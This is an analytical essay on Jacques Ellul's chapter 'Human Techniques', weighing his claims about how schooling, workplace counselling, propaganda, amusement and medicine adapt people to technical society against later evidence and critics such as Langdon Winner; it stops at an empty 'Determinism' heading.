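# Jacques Ellul on "human techniques" and the adaptation of people to machines

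## Why Ellul thought people had to be adapted to machines

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and Protestant lay theologian who taught in the law faculty at Bordeaux. The Vichy government dismissed him from a university post in 1940, and he joined the Resistance. *Technique and Control*, a recent book on his sociology, recounts that he drew all his life on Karl Marx and the theologian Karl Barth, whose ideas are hard to reconcile. He came to think that "technique" had taken the place Marx gave to capitalism as the force driving modern history.

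Ellul's *The Technological Society* came out in Paris in 1954 as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* and attracted little notice. In 1961 the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to a Californian research centre, the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions. John Wilkinson, who worked there, translated it, and Alfred A. Knopf, who had taken to calling the project "Knopf's folly", published the English version in 1964. The English text includes material later than 1954. It has a new foreword dated January 1964, and its fifth chapter cites an outbreak of disorder in Sweden in December 1956 and a medical journal of November 1960. Wilkinson also warned that he could not check the quotations because Ellul gave no page references, so the wording of some English quotations changed when they were translated into French and back.

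Chapter 5, "Human Techniques", is the last long chapter, followed only by a short look at the future. The earlier chapters define technique, describe its general character and trace it through the economy and the state.

Ellul uses "technique" to mean all the methods, in any field, that people have worked out by reason to be as efficient as possible at the time. Machines are one part of this, and he thinks they are no longer the most important part. He gives the example of an economic plan, which takes no particular movement of the hands to draw up. It is still technique because the planners calculate which of the available means is most efficient. An African swordsmith may make an excellent sword by following an inherited pattern, but he does not deliberately compare designs, as an ethnologist does when tabulating the efficiency of different blades. Modern technique begins when people make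 such comparisons in everything they do, looking for the one best means.

Human techniques are methods applied to people themselves, such as schooling, propaganda and medicine. They were the last techniques to develop, and Ellul begins by asking why anyone needed them.

### Three pressures

Ellul's answer starts with work and war. He grants that work has become shorter and less tiring, but objects to the kind of attention it requires. A craftsman had to be present in what he did and could recognise himself in the product. The modern employee has to be "absent", in the sense that he must be alert, critical and efficient in the service of a process whose purposes are not his. Total war goes further, exposing everyone to noise, speed and a fear that no personal act can relieve. Ellul holds that ordinary life now repeats this strain at lower intensity, in eight motionless hours at a desk, in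 bad air, and in a small room above an anonymous street. He thinks people can bear all this if their morale holds, but nobody can naturally sustain the will it takes year after year, so somebody has to supply it from outside.

Ellul also thinks that machines, clocks, cities and organisations have replaced nature as the place where people live, and that this technical milieu has altered space, time and motion. He argues that air travel has opened the globe to a few, while most people have less room to move and can see less far than a medieval townsman, who could walk out of the gates into open country. Until the fourteenth century, on his account, people measured time by needs and events, with church bells as a rough guide. Public clocks appeared towards the end of that century and private ones in the sixteenth, and people gradually came to eat and sleep by the clock rather than when they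 were hungry or sleepy. He agrees with the historian Lewis Mumford that the clock is the most important machine of modern culture, since all organisation of work depends on it.

Ellul's most original argument here concerns motion. Gilbreth, a pioneer of motion study in industry, broke a worker's gestures down into points on a curve to find the most efficient path. Ellul accepts this as science but objects when the curve becomes the standard. A gesture ordinarily expresses the person who makes it, and the analysis discards that expression as secondary. The standard also spreads beyond the factory, because faster and more exact machines leave the people around them less room for clumsy or idiosyncratic movement. Ellul gives the example of frightened old people trying to cross a Paris street.

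The remaining pressure is mass society, in which small communities have dissolved and organisations deal with people as interchangeable members of a large whole. Ellul says that earlier societies took much of their character from their members, but mass society arose for technical reasons, without anyone wanting it, and its members have not adapted to it. He draws here on the psychoanalyst Karen Horney. In his summary of her view, people still profess a secularised Christianity and its ideal of brotherly relations, but they live by competition, even in friendship and sex, and this contradiction causes anxiety and neurosis.

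Ellul says that this clash "corresponds exactly" to the one between individualist and mass society, but I doubt any reader would guess this from the summary alone. Competition is, if anything, an individualist norm. Horney's diagnosis, as Ellul reports it, supports the general idea that people suffer when professed and actual norms conflict, but it gives little support to the particular claim that they suffer from becoming a mass.

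### Changing the person

One could address the misfit between people and their surroundings by changing either. Ellul reports that acting on the techniques themselves "appeared to be impossible", a premise that critics later called deterministic. The question therefore became how to act on human beings. Ellul uses "adaptation" to mean reshaping people to suit the technical milieu. The individual can stay as he was and grow steadily more neurotic, less efficient and less employable, or he can undergo a change of mind so large that he needs human techniques to help him with it.

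Ellul's best illustration comes from the French sociologist of work Georges Friedmann, and concerns a production line that stops itself. If one worker, tired or fed up, falls behind, the line halts and the others have to wait. He sees that he is costing his colleagues wages, and guilt makes him return to the common speed even though he is just as tired as before. Nobody has to shout at him, and the line's pace stays the same.

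The case shows how little design a human technique may need. Ellul says that such stimulants often arise spontaneously from the conditions of life. But he passes over the fact that the guilt depends on a rule tying one worker's pay to another's speed. Managers could change the rule, run the line more slowly or put a spare worker beside it, so the surroundings are fixed here only in that managers prefer not to change them.

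A humane slogan of the period held that the drive for production must stop where it endangers "the equilibrium of the whole man". Ellul thinks the slogan is empty because this equilibrium is not a fixed point. Psychological methods can restore a person's balance at a higher or lower level, which moves the limit. Much of the chapter's argument depends on this step. If it is right, no amount of strain is ever a reason to stop, because strain is treated as another problem to fix.

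### The quarrel over technical humanism

Many of Ellul's contemporaries hoped that the human sciences (psychology, sociology and related fields) would make technique serve people, a position he calls technical humanism. In his account, they argued that technique had already freed people from much hunger and toil, and that psychology might free them inwardly as well, even from the rule of technicians. They also argued that a method works badly when the person using it hates it, so the pursuit of efficiency gives engineers a reason to study fatigue, pleasure, nerves and opinions. Finally, they thought a science of the whole person might put back together what specialised work had pulled apart.

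The argument about efficiency is the strong one, and Ellul treats it as such. He wants better lighting, safer machines and less exhausting work, and asks who could possibly plead for slums or industrial injuries. (These are changes to the surroundings, which sits awkwardly with his earlier statement that technological society modifies nothing in the environment and acts only on people. The defensible version is that it modifies what it can without loss of output.)

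Ellul denies that this attention to people is humanism. He says technicians notice a person only when that person gets in the way of the process. They deal with the obstacle, and then philosophers announce that technique has discovered Man. He compares this to American farming, where large-scale methods were ruining the soil and nature lovers protested to no effect. Then yields fell, and researchers found that careless cultivation used up trace elements in the earth. The experts recommended gentler treatment because they wanted the harvest, but everyone rejoiced at the new "respect" for the soil.

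Ellul anticipates the objection that people benefit from being looked after whatever the motive, just as soil does. He replies that care given for the sake of yield lasts only as long as the yield depends on it. If brutal exploitation ever became more advantageous, nothing in technique itself would prevent it. Only a technique that subordinated its power in principle to human interests could offer any assurance, and he sees no sign of one.

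I think this argument succeeds against the claim that kinder factories prove that technique serves human beings, since they prove only that kindness and output have coincided so far. But the argument does not show that the coincidence must end, or that nothing outside technique could preserve the gains if it did. A safety rule that managers first accepted for the sake of output can become a law or part of a union contract, which binds them even after the original reason no longer applies. Ellul's scene includes technicians and admiring men of letters, but no legislators or unions.

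The soil comparison also has a weakness that helps Ellul's case. Farmers had to respect the soil because, as he notes, nobody had found an artificial way to replace the trace elements. If people's endurance can be replenished artificially, their exhaustion need never force anyone to treat them better. The reply to the humanists therefore depends on how far psychological methods can extend human endurance, and Ellul's chief evidence for this is the bombing of Germany.

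### German morale under the bombs

Ellul says that American investigators had to conclude that, by 1944, bombing had not noticeably reduced German industrial production, and that German workers were working with the same enthusiasm as before. He attributes this to propaganda, and adds that morale, "and morale alone", kept people going.

The investigators belonged to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the American government set up in November 1944. Ellul is close to right about production. According to the Survey's summary report of September 1945, which Air University Press reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), German war production kept rising under the city raids until the autumn of 1944, and a general collapse began only in December. According to the same report, Germans continued "to work efficiently as long as the physical means of production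 remained".

Ellul is wrong about enthusiasm. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) drew on interviews with 3,711 German civilians, captured letters and the regime's own morale reports, and concluded that bombing "seriously depressed" morale. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost. Of 58 industrial informants in five heavily bombed cities, 35 described a decline in job performance, and falling enthusiasm was among the chief problems. The investigators estimated that output per hour fell by probably no less than 10 per cent overall and attributed most of the loss to morale, though they relied on what plant officials told them after the surrender. Absenteeism in the last year of the war was more than double the British and American wartime rates. The raids also helped to discredit propaganda,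 since anyone could see Allied aircraft flying overhead unopposed.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey says people went on working mainly because of terror, and after that because of habits of discipline and work. It gives propaganda some credit for keeping despair from turning into resistance. It also found that the heaviest bombing left people apathetic and therefore easier to control.

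This weakens Ellul's argument as well as his example, because he relies on the German case to show that technicians can create the will to endure. The Survey found that the population had largely lost that will but kept going to work out of habit and fear of the police. A society can evidently get a great deal of work from demoralised people, so psychological adaptation looks less necessary and less powerful than Ellul supposed. *Technique and Control* nevertheless repeats his claim, and even says that worker morale stayed high until the end of the war.

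### Useless work and the lost countryside

The other premise that can be checked is that modern work is "aimless, useless, and callous", and that workers deeply feel and resent this. *Technique and Control* cites contrary evidence from the American Working Conditions Survey, which the RAND Corporation, Harvard Medical School and the University of California, Los Angeles ran with a representative sample of more than 6,000 workers. In 2015, 63 per cent said they were doing useful work. The survey had a fifth wave in September 2018, but the book gives no later figure for this question.

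A 2015 survey of Americans can't establish what French workers felt in 1954. But as a general description of modern work, Ellul's claim doesn't fit the majority of this sample, who called their work useful, though more than a third did not. A defender might reply that a successful human technique would make workers feel useful. Ellul's claim was about what workers feel, however, and if no answer from workers could count against it, it is no longer a claim about them.

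The same survey gives Ellul more support on the pace of work. Two-thirds of respondents worked at high speed or to tight deadlines, and half did some of their work in their free time to keep up. *Technique and Control* also reports that almost a quarter of American adults said they had received a diagnosis of anxiety, depression or emotional distress within the previous year, and rightly allows that broader diagnosis and better records may explain part of that figure. Strain seems to be common, then, even though many people find their work worth doing. Ellul treats strain and meaningless work as a single complaint, but they can occur separately.

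Ellul may also have been nostalgic. *Technique and Control* finds that his picture of city life "smacks of romanticism about the past" and ignores how attractive technical civilisation is to many who live in it. In the 1964 foreword, Ellul says he makes no reference to any age when people were free and happy, and that taboo and ritual determined the lives of earlier people as surely as technique determines ours. His reply covers freedom but doesn't account for the proud craftsman, the fields beyond the town wall, or the repeated phrase that man "was made" to walk at six kilometres an hour and breathe good air. Those passages describe people as once suited to their world, but leave out the hunger and disease they lived with.

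Much of Ellul's argument doesn't depend on comparisons with the past, because showing that present conditions demand more than people can spontaneously give takes only evidence about the present. But he also writes that the human race as a whole has never before had to exert itself so much, and that crushing labour used to fall only on slaves and warriors. To support these claims, he would need to describe an ordinary peasant's year, including the months before the harvest, but he gives no such description.

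## How school, work, propaganda, amusement, sport and medicine are said to adapt people

If people can't meet these demands unaided, someone has to equip them to do so. Ellul describes the great teachers, leaders and agitators of the past as artists, because they influenced people through flair, intuition and personal contact. He thinks this art is too slow and uneven when a whole population is under strain, so influence has to become a technique.

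To adapt people, human technique must be general, reaching every person in every area of life; objective, so that the method works whoever applies it; and permanent, acting steadily from birth to death.

Ellul also sees three signs that the change has begun. First, vocational counsellors, propagandists and public-relations men take from psychology only what they can use and look down on the rest. Second, they measure people with opinion polls and psychological tests. Third, they experiment, above all in the army, where a recruit has lost his usual ties and forms new ones under daily observation. Researchers can study a group of recruits from its first day and apply what they learn in factories, while the soldiers take their new habits home.

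The criterion of objectivity matters most, since Ellul says it would be enough to turn an art into a technique. But he also says that progressive education needs a "remarkable pedagogue", and that most of the other human techniques depend just as heavily on the person applying them because they are so new. By his own test, most of them were still partly arts when he wrote. He is describing a change still under way, though he often writes as if it were complete.

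### The happy school

Ellul remembers the French schools of his time for their barred windows, brown walls, worn benches and teachers whom pupils saw as enemies. Progressive education offers bright rooms, understanding teachers and learning through play, ideally in classes of no more than fifteen. Children work things out from what they observe instead of memorising lessons. Ellul calls this "a perfectly valid program". He admits that France had applied it badly, with too few qualified teachers and the old examinations still in place, but he expects these problems to pass.

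Ellul's objection starts from a speech that Maria Montessori, the Italian doctor and educator, gave to UNESCO. She wanted schools to awaken a social conscience in children, so that they would know how to act for the good of humanity, and she thought peace depended more on education than on politics. Ellul reasons that such a programme can't leave anyone out, since one untrained person might become another Hitler. He argues that only the state can reach everyone, so private schooling must end. In practice, he adds, "the good of humanity" will mean whatever the existing society takes it to mean, and children will learn to fit society as it is.

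Ellul has no doubt that the method makes people better balanced and "happier" (the quotation marks are his). He says this is the danger, because it makes them happy in surroundings that would normally have made them unhappy.

This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because unhappiness is ordinarily a sign that something is wrong with a person's life. If educators shape children to be content in certain surroundings, their later contentment is no longer evidence that the surroundings are good. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in an introduction to the book quoted by Mind Matters (2023), writes that for Ellul "even the outward show of happiness" requires total acquiescence. The schooling Ellul describes is more troubling, because the children's happiness may be real.

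But the argument shows only that happiness is not evidence either way. Ellul goes further and calls the progressive school "the pinnacle of human submission". That would be true only if the children lost the ability to object. He reasons that opposing society causes serious personality difficulties, so a method that aims at mental balance has to aim at conformity. This is doubtful, since a mentally balanced person can still oppose much in society.

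Montessori seems to have wanted people of that kind. In a speech to the board of the new UNESCO Institute for Education, Montessori (1951) described children as "the only population without rights", said that schools enslaved them, and urged the board to "forget the problems and concentrate on the person". According to the Association Montessori Internationale's *Maria Montessori* (2025), she also wrote against Italy's colonial wars and wanted children represented in legislatures.

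Other parts of Montessori's programme fit Ellul's description well. In the same speech she called for a "science of man", comparable to nuclear science, and for education that began at birth. The Association Montessori Internationale says she proposed a Ministry of the Child in every government and compulsory training for future parents, and describes her aim as raising "balanced, socially conscious, and conflict-averse adults". Ellul was right about how far the method was meant to reach, but less fair about its purpose. He could reply that her purpose would make no difference once states ran the schools, but he would need to support that prediction separately.

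A more familiar objection is that every upbringing fits children to their society. Ellul answers a general version of it later in the chapter, in a passage included in Ted Lewis's *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques," The Technological Society (1954)* (2024). He says that people have until now adapted through contact with their circumstances, "with all this implies in laxness, misfitting, and excess", but that in future experts will calculate the adaptation. *Technique and Control* gives a similar answer for schools, arguing that educators now apply social science throughout a child's development and prepare children for constant change, whereas earlier schools taught obedience and routine.

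The difference matters because a loose upbringing leaves some people who find their society intolerable and say so. A precise upbringing would leave fewer of them, and Ellul fears that those who still couldn't adapt would have no place. But this answer holds only to the extent that the methods are precise, and Ellul called the French results meagre. He thought it would take at least half a century for people educated in the new way to mature. That time has passed, and *Technique and Control* describes Montessori's method as popular in many circles, which is far from universal.

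The same book describes American universities cutting costs with auditorium classes of hundreds and machine-marked tests, so the pursuit of efficiency can also work against the happy school Ellul predicted. He also predicted that people would judge education by its usefulness in producing technicians, and this has held up better. *Technique and Control* cites a 2024 survey in which 51 per cent of American students said they had enrolled in higher education to raise their earning potential.

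### The counsellor who listens

Until the new schools produce a new generation, society has to adapt people who are already adults, and it does much of this at work. Ellul says that factory owners at first simply put workers among the machines. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor and the carmaker Henry Ford then raised output by dividing up tasks and prescribing how to do them. Later, managers noticed that bored or hostile workers produced less, so they took an interest in workers' feelings.

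Yonatan Reshef, a professor of business, traces this last step in *Elton Mayo & The Human Relations Movement*. From 1927, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne works moved six women to a separate room, where five of them assembled telephone relays and the sixth supplied parts. The researchers introduced rest breaks, light meals and shorter hours, and output rose. When they took these away for twelve weeks, output fell, but not to its original level. The psychologist Elton Mayo concluded that the women had become a team and worked well because they felt free from coercion. (Early in the study they had also moved to a pay scheme that rewarded their own effort, so the result is hard to interpret.)

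Mayo advised managers to listen to workers and encourage informal groups. Reshef points out that the specialised jobs and the power structure would not change, and managers would consult workers on matters such as the colour of the restroom walls.

Ellul's best example is the workplace counsellor, a psychologist whom the firm employs to hear workers' complaints. The counsellor promises not to repeat them to management, offers no advice and has no power to change anything. The worker feels better for having talked. The firm benefits because he has aired his grievance in private instead of discussing it with other workers, which might have started a revolt. Ellul names no factory where counselling prevented one, but counsellors of this kind did exist. Eilbirt (1957), writing in a business-history journal, described personnel counselling as a specialised staff function that had become established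 over the previous half-century.

Ellul also argues that the remedies create new strains. One firm's office machines were designed to be physically easy to use, but the concentration they required exhausted the operators. Productivity fell markedly after only four years, and the firm needed another remedy.

Ellul thinks trade unions offer no way out, because they have become technical organisations themselves and make workers easier to organise. He grants that they have improved workers' lives, which is a large concession, since even a bureaucratic union can make such gains binding. Ellul also seems to have trusted the management literature too much. Reshef says that the human relations movement waned in the 1950s, and that Mayo had a pervasive effect on managers' ideology but a rather limited one on what they did.

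### Finding the aptitudes the economy needs

Some people settle easily into assembly-line work and others become neurotic, so a method of telling them apart is useful. Vocational guidance is supposed to direct each young person to the work that suits him best. Ellul relies on the French sociologist Pierre Naville, who noticed that counsellors kept finding the aptitudes that employers needed at the time. During the unemployment of 1932 to 1937, they steered young people away from mechanical work and textiles. When metallurgy grew between 1937 and 1939, they identified young people as future metalworkers, and in 1940 they judged a great many to be naturally suited to farming.

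Ellul doesn't think the tests were fraudulent. People are flexible, and counsellors developed whichever abilities were in demand. The number of French children who received guidance rose from 60,000 in 1944 to 250,000 in 1950, and about three-quarters of parents followed the advice. Guidance places young people in jobs they can probably do and may well enjoy, and it supplies the workers the economy needs.

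Ellul argues that vocational guidance has to serve the economy because the alternative is absurd. His example is a scheme by the philosopher Otto Neurath that put individual aptitude first. Under it, if counsellors found no future mechanics, the machine shops would have to close until some turned up. But a counsellor can consider both the child and the available jobs, and a child benefits from knowing where the jobs are. *Technique and Control* says that a young person today would be foolish to ignore the economy's future needs.

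Naville's evidence supports a narrower complaint, that counsellors present the state of the labour market as a fact about the boy they are advising. If they told him that metalworks are hiring, he could weigh that against his own wishes, but it is much harder for him to argue when they tell him that he is a natural metalworker.

### Propaganda and the loss of judgement

Ellul uses the word "propaganda", for want of a better one, to cover advertising and public relations as well as state campaigns. Propaganda combines mass media, which reach millions of people while addressing each one individually, with psychological knowledge of what will move them. Advertisers had combined the two by 1910 because they needed to persuade large numbers of people to do something simple. Governments followed, clumsily in the First World War and more scientifically after the Russian Revolution.

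Propagandists reduce a doctrine to a programme, the programme to slogans, and the slogans to pictures that trigger a reflex. They then surround people with the message through posters in the street, handbills at work, films in the evening and the radio at home. Eventually people stop noticing it and can sincerely say there is no propaganda. Propagandists also supply an enemy to blame, which lets everyone else feel innocent.

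According to Ellul, propaganda takes away people's critical judgement, gives them a good conscience, and makes them regard certain questions as closed. In his view, the state can then move them in any direction, including the opposite of the one it chose last year. He denies that competing parties protect the citizen by contradicting one another, because each party works on his unconscious instead of giving him reasons.

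The evidence for these effects is poor. Ellul says that neurosis and crime decline under propaganda, but he argues circularly that we can believe Nazi and American wartime statistics "because they fit so well with everything else we know". He also tells sceptical readers that if they listen to the radio, read newspapers and go to the cinema, the description fits them, though they won't be aware of it, so no reader's experience could count against the theory. It is also unclear how Ellul kept his own judgement, unless it was because propaganda in France was, as he says, still remarkably inefficient.

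Sweden is a better test because Ellul calls the Swedes the most "integrated" and adapted people in the world. In *Adapting to Modernity*, Zimmer (2026) studied the films that Vattenfall, the Swedish state power board, made in the 1950s, when people in the north were protesting against its dams. One film shows a farmer resettled by the board and raises the question of whether he is happier now that he is better off. Its narrator describes the northerners as individualists who "had difficulty adapting, subordinating themselves". By the press office's count, the board's films reached about 3.1 million people in 1959. Zimmer finds the same language of adaptation among Swedish social scientists, politicians, managers and trade unionists, and argues that it turned a political conflict over dams into a matter of personal adjustment.

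This is strong independent evidence for Ellul's key word, and for the habit of trying to change people's feelings when one could change the plan. It is also evidence against his view of the Swedes, since public protest stopped an entire lake project in 1956 and Vattenfall had to negotiate a settlement with its opponents in 1962. Zimmer studied what the films were meant to do, not what viewers felt, but many Swedes evidently remained unadapted.

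### Amusement and sport

Amusement uses the same media as propaganda, but Ellul thinks it arises spontaneously, because people want it. A man who finds his work meaningless and is frightened to think about his life can go to the cinema and be a hero for two hours. Television keeps the family in one room and spares them from talking, so a couple can live together for years without really meeting. Ellul says the people who make radio programmes are not cynics, since they need the same escape themselves. He marvels at an organisation that "provides the antidote as it distills the poison". The viewer gets real relief but goes back to work the next day with nothing changed.

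Ellul's most striking example is Butlin's, the British chain of holiday camps. Each camp could take 4,000 people and kept them busy with games, songs and meals from seven in the morning until midnight. Butlin boasted that nobody was left alone for a moment. Some 400,000 people went in 1947, and Ellul says this success verifies his thesis that people want to lose consciousness of their situation. The attendance shows only that people liked the camps. They may have wanted company or a fortnight without cooking, and Ellul quotes no campers on why they went.

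Some of the details about home life are out of date. *Technique and Control* estimates that 82 per cent of American homes have at least two television sets, so family members who watch television instead of talking need not be in the same room.

Ellul finds the factory's methods in sport, which uses the stopwatch, trains exact movements and pursues records, even though it looks like an escape from industrial life. He contrasts the Greeks, who exercised to develop the body harmoniously, with the Romans, who exercised to make soldiers more efficient, and thinks the Roman view now prevails. In his account, players relax while practising the discipline and team spirit that employers and governments want.

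Ellul supports the link between sport and industry by claiming that the best athletes are working-class because machine work trains their muscles and reflexes. *Technique and Control* suggests a more likely reason, that sport is one of the few ways for poor children to improve their social position. The comparison with factory methods also fits competitive sport much better than a casual game among friends.

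### Why medicine gets a minor role

Ellul considers hormones, brain surgery and drugs unimportant as ways of changing people and calls the public's fear of them a "red herring", though he admits that medicine is outside his competence. He argues that only the state would use such methods systematically, and that it would use them on enemies and undesirables, because it needs everyone else whole and able to serve it. Each operation would also require a separate decision and might provoke a public outcry. Propaganda can achieve the same result on a mass scale, and the state can already imprison or execute individual opponents.

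The argument is sensible about lobotomies and truth drugs, but it has dated badly on psychiatric medication. *Technique and Control* criticises Ellul for overlooking drugs that help people tolerate their lives or perform better, and reports that almost 16 per cent of American adults took prescription medication for their mental health in 2019. *Mental Health Treatment Among Adults* (National Center for Health Statistics, 2026) puts the 2024 figure at 19.3 per cent, and reports that 14.0 per cent received counselling or therapy.

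Most of these patients take their medication voluntarily, and it often helps them keep working, whereas Ellul pictured the state imposing treatments that degrade people. Their treatment fits his general theory better than his own examples do, because a society that needs capable people has good reason to welcome a treatment that keeps them capable. A pill also comes closer to his criterion of objectivity than progressive teaching does, because its effect depends much less on the talent of whoever provides it.

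However, the figures don't show that all these people are being adapted to the technical milieu. Mental illness has many causes, and someone who recovers from depression may be better able to leave a bad job or fight to improve it. Applying Ellul's argument here would require knowing what patients do once they feel better, which prescription counts don't measure.

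## How the techniques join up, and how the argument was revised and attacked up to the 1990s

A psychiatrist treating a patient's depression, a vocational counsellor advising a school-leaver and a film director entertaining an audience can each truthfully say that he deals with only a small part of a person and leaves the rest alone. Ellul accepts this and thinks it explains why so few people protest. The Nazis caused a scandal partly because they seized whole people, with names, trades and neighbours, and hurt them openly. Specialists work painlessly on one part of a person and, if asked whom the work is for, say that it serves Man, an abstraction that commits them to nothing.

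Ellul thinks the specialists overlook that they are all working on the same people. He calls the combining of their techniques on a person "convergence" and compares it to projectors in a theatre. Each projector has its own colour and direction, and one can predict their combined effect only by looking at the object they light. Nobody coordinates the techniques. He says most technicians are unaware of the convergence, and some dislike it. It follows that one can't tell whether a person remains intact by examining each technique separately.

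That reasoning is sound, but influences can also cancel out. Advertisers make people want what they don't have, while counsellors try to make them content. Ellul's partial answer is that human techniques need money, staff and time, which only a productive economy supplies, so any technique that seriously hindered production would lose its support. This explains how the techniques could tend in one direction without anyone directing them. But two techniques that both help business can still pull a person in opposite directions.

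Ellul expected the separate techniques eventually to cover every part of a person's life and absorb even revolt against them, a state he called integration. When he wrote, the techniques still fitted together badly, and he thought specialists would need "a new technique of organization" to unite them.

### Dissociation and anaesthesia

Meanwhile, Ellul thinks techniques divide each person internally. He objects to the common advice to make repetitive work so automatic that workers can daydream while their hands move. He concedes that this approach produces contented workers, and probably less tired ones. But it separates thought from action for much of the day, and he believes people develop their personalities through work.

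Friedmann hoped that shorter hours would let people develop in their leisure instead. Ellul replies that organised amusement already fills leisure, and that Friedmann's hope would require a working day of three or four hours at most. Even then, a man who became cultivated in his free time might find those few hours of mechanical work intolerable, and the organisers of work would hardly welcome that. Ellul dismisses the example of gardeners and people who potter about the house by asking what proportion of the population they are, but gives no figure.

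Ellul uses "technical anesthesia" to mean making such conditions painless. A worker suffers from the pace of a machine, so an efficiency expert makes his movements automatic to save energy. A psychologist finds this intolerable and tries to free the worker by drawing up a programme for his whole life as well as his job, which eases his suffering but gives him more rules to follow.

Ellul's other example is the police. Citizens fear a brutal force that makes arbitrary arrests, so the state replaces it with a scientific one that keeps a file on everybody. The new police can find anyone at any moment and therefore seldom need to, so citizens are less afraid even though the state has more control over them. Ellul says the essence of such methods is "to render unnoticeable the disadvantages that other techniques have created".

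Ellul's argument about anaesthesia is convincing only for remedies that numb people to a harm, but he does not distinguish these from remedies that remove the harm. Ending arbitrary arrests, for example, removes a harm. But officials still hold a power they could abuse, which is a reason for courts and for legal limits on files.

### What happens to revolt

Ellul expects readers to object that people still resist through art, sex, religion and politics. He answers with the example of a solitary camper who does escape for a weekend. When thousands follow him, they start fires and trespass, so officials set up compulsory sites and issue licences. A rebellious writer also depends on a publisher, who needs sales. *Krokodil*, the official Soviet satirical magazine, expressed its readers' grievances better than they could themselves, and Ellul thinks this satisfied them until the next issue. Mass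 communication spreads the revolt of a few people and so "appeases the need of the millions for revolt".

Ellul explains mass enthusiasm in a similar way. As technical constraints close off other outlets, religious feeling concentrates on a few objects, such as the Nazi or Communist cause or the American nation, and organisers can then direct it. He leaves the churches out of his list of revolts because he thinks they lost any capacity to revolt long ago.

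The argument is weakest on jazz. Ellul says enslaved Black Americans created it as a release from despair, and with it "shut every door to freedom". But jazz emerged around 1900, a generation after abolition. In the years before the English translation appeared, Black Americans sang at the marches that helped to win the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Songs and books can relieve anger, but they can also bring angry people together, and Ellul does not explain how to tell in advance which will happen.

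### The scientists' year 2000

In his short closing chapter, Ellul discusses scientists who looked forward to a fully technical world. In 1960 the French weekly *L'Express* published forecasts for the year 2000 by American and Soviet scientists. They expected routine trips to the moon, wholly synthetic food and a population that had quadrupled and then stabilized. Electronic banks would send knowledge straight into the nervous system, so nobody would need to study. Natural reproduction would be illegal. The geneticist Hermann Muller wanted people everywhere to use stored eggs and sperm from outstanding donors, and he preferred donors who had been dead for a long time.

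Ellul says that to bring about the future the scientists promised, somebody would have to deal with the unemployment caused by automation, move a billion and a half people out of farming, and stop couples from having children naturally. He sees only one means of doing this, a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. He marvels that the scientists saw no contradiction between promising to reshape human desires at will and promising to protect freedom.

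One specialist in nervous diseases expected to be able to make people feel happy without any real basis for it. Ellul argues that if this is possible, nobody needs the promised comforts, and the last motive for pursuing technical progress disappears.

Many of the forecasts failed. World population roughly doubled between 1960 and 2000, and by then nobody had walked on the moon since 1972. This counts against the scientists more than against Ellul, who doubted that humanity would get through the transition. But he was wrong to think that only dictatorship could manage upheaval on this scale. Millions of people in Western Europe and Japan left farming after 1950 under elected governments, often because other work paid better. His argument does hold for a ban on natural reproduction, which would surely need coercion.

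### Ellul's later steps

In *Propagandes* (1962), Ellul distinguished propaganda that stirs people up against an order from propaganda that integrates them into one. In chapter 5 of his earlier book he had mostly described deliberate campaigns, with slogans and an enemy, though he already thought that advertisers sell a way of life along with their goods. *Propagandes* gives much more weight to the slow, often unplanned pressure of integration. This makes his account fit peaceful democracies better but harder to test, because almost anything in a culture can count as propaganda. According to *Technique and Control*, he warned that people who think propaganda harmless are less able to resist it, and he wanted to make them "aware of their frailty and their vulnerability".

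The essay "The Technological Order", usually dated 1963, came out of a conference in Santa Barbara in March 1962. According to Matlack (2014), the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sponsored the week-long meeting, at which some two dozen experts discussed technology and human affairs. In the essay, Ellul conceded that psychological methods could prevent illness and secure "a certain happiness", but only by making people "happily subordinate to their new environment", without giving them any control over technique. In chapter 5 he had doubted that the "joyous robot" yet existed, but here he argued that his objection would stand even if these methods completely succeeded in making people happy.

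In *Le Système technicien* (1977, translated as *The Technological System* in 1980), Ellul argued that computers supply the technique of organisation that convergence had lacked, because they pass information between techniques that specialists had developed separately and so allow them to work as one system. But in a passage that *Technique and Control* quotes, he says there is always "something unpredictable, incoherent, and irreducible in the social body", and that nobody can seriously maintain that society and the technical system have become identical. On this later view, people's ordinary unpredictability keeps interrupting the tendency towards integration.

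By the time of *Le Bluff technologique* (1988), Ellul was mainly attacking exaggerated promises about technology. He argued that computers are not intelligent because human intelligence belongs to a living person with a body, feelings and imagination, whereas a computer only processes information. This is a claim about what intelligence is, and it sets no clear limit on what computers can do. It also matters little to his older argument, since people had adapted to the production line without anyone calling it intelligent. In the foreword to the English version, *The Technological Bluff*, he complained about critics who had called him an enemy of technique and then announced that he had softened and now found it ambivalent. He was right that this view was not new, since he had already called technique ambivalent in the 1977 book.

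### When the means change the ends

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) described another kind of adaptation, "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Winner thinks that people often let the available tools shape what they want, although they usually imagine that they decide what they want first. Speed-reading courses, for example, treat reading as the intake of information per minute, so by their standard a reader who stops to think is reading badly. American pupils preparing for machine-marked entrance tests practised what the tests could measure. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers feared schools would stop requiring writing if the tests left it out.

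Winner finds the same reversal in large organisations. A big manufacturer depends on suppliers, customers and regulators it doesn't control, so its managers reduce the uncertainty by buying suppliers, signing long contracts and influencing legislation. The firm now helps to set the goals of the customers and voters who were supposed to determine its own.

Winner's claim differs from Ellul's in what gets adapted. Ellul is concerned with people who have to change to endure a strain, whereas Winner's pupils may feel perfectly well, and need no psychologist, while their idea of education shrinks to fit the test. As Winner acknowledges, Ellul also argued that ends such as happiness and justice had become empty words. But Ellul concluded that efficiency then determines every choice automatically, leaving the human being as "a device for recording effects and results". Winner is more cautious. He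 doesn't call the change necessary, and his description of modern technology as "badly made" implies that people could make it better. His claim is also easier to check, because one can compare an organisation's original purpose with the one its managers later pursue.

Theodore Kaczynski, who had read Ellul, argued in *Industrial Society and Its Future* that industrial society has to modify people to suit its needs. *The Washington Post* published the manifesto in 1995, after his bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society, whereas Ellul had written that "it is not a question of getting rid of" technique.

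### Determinism

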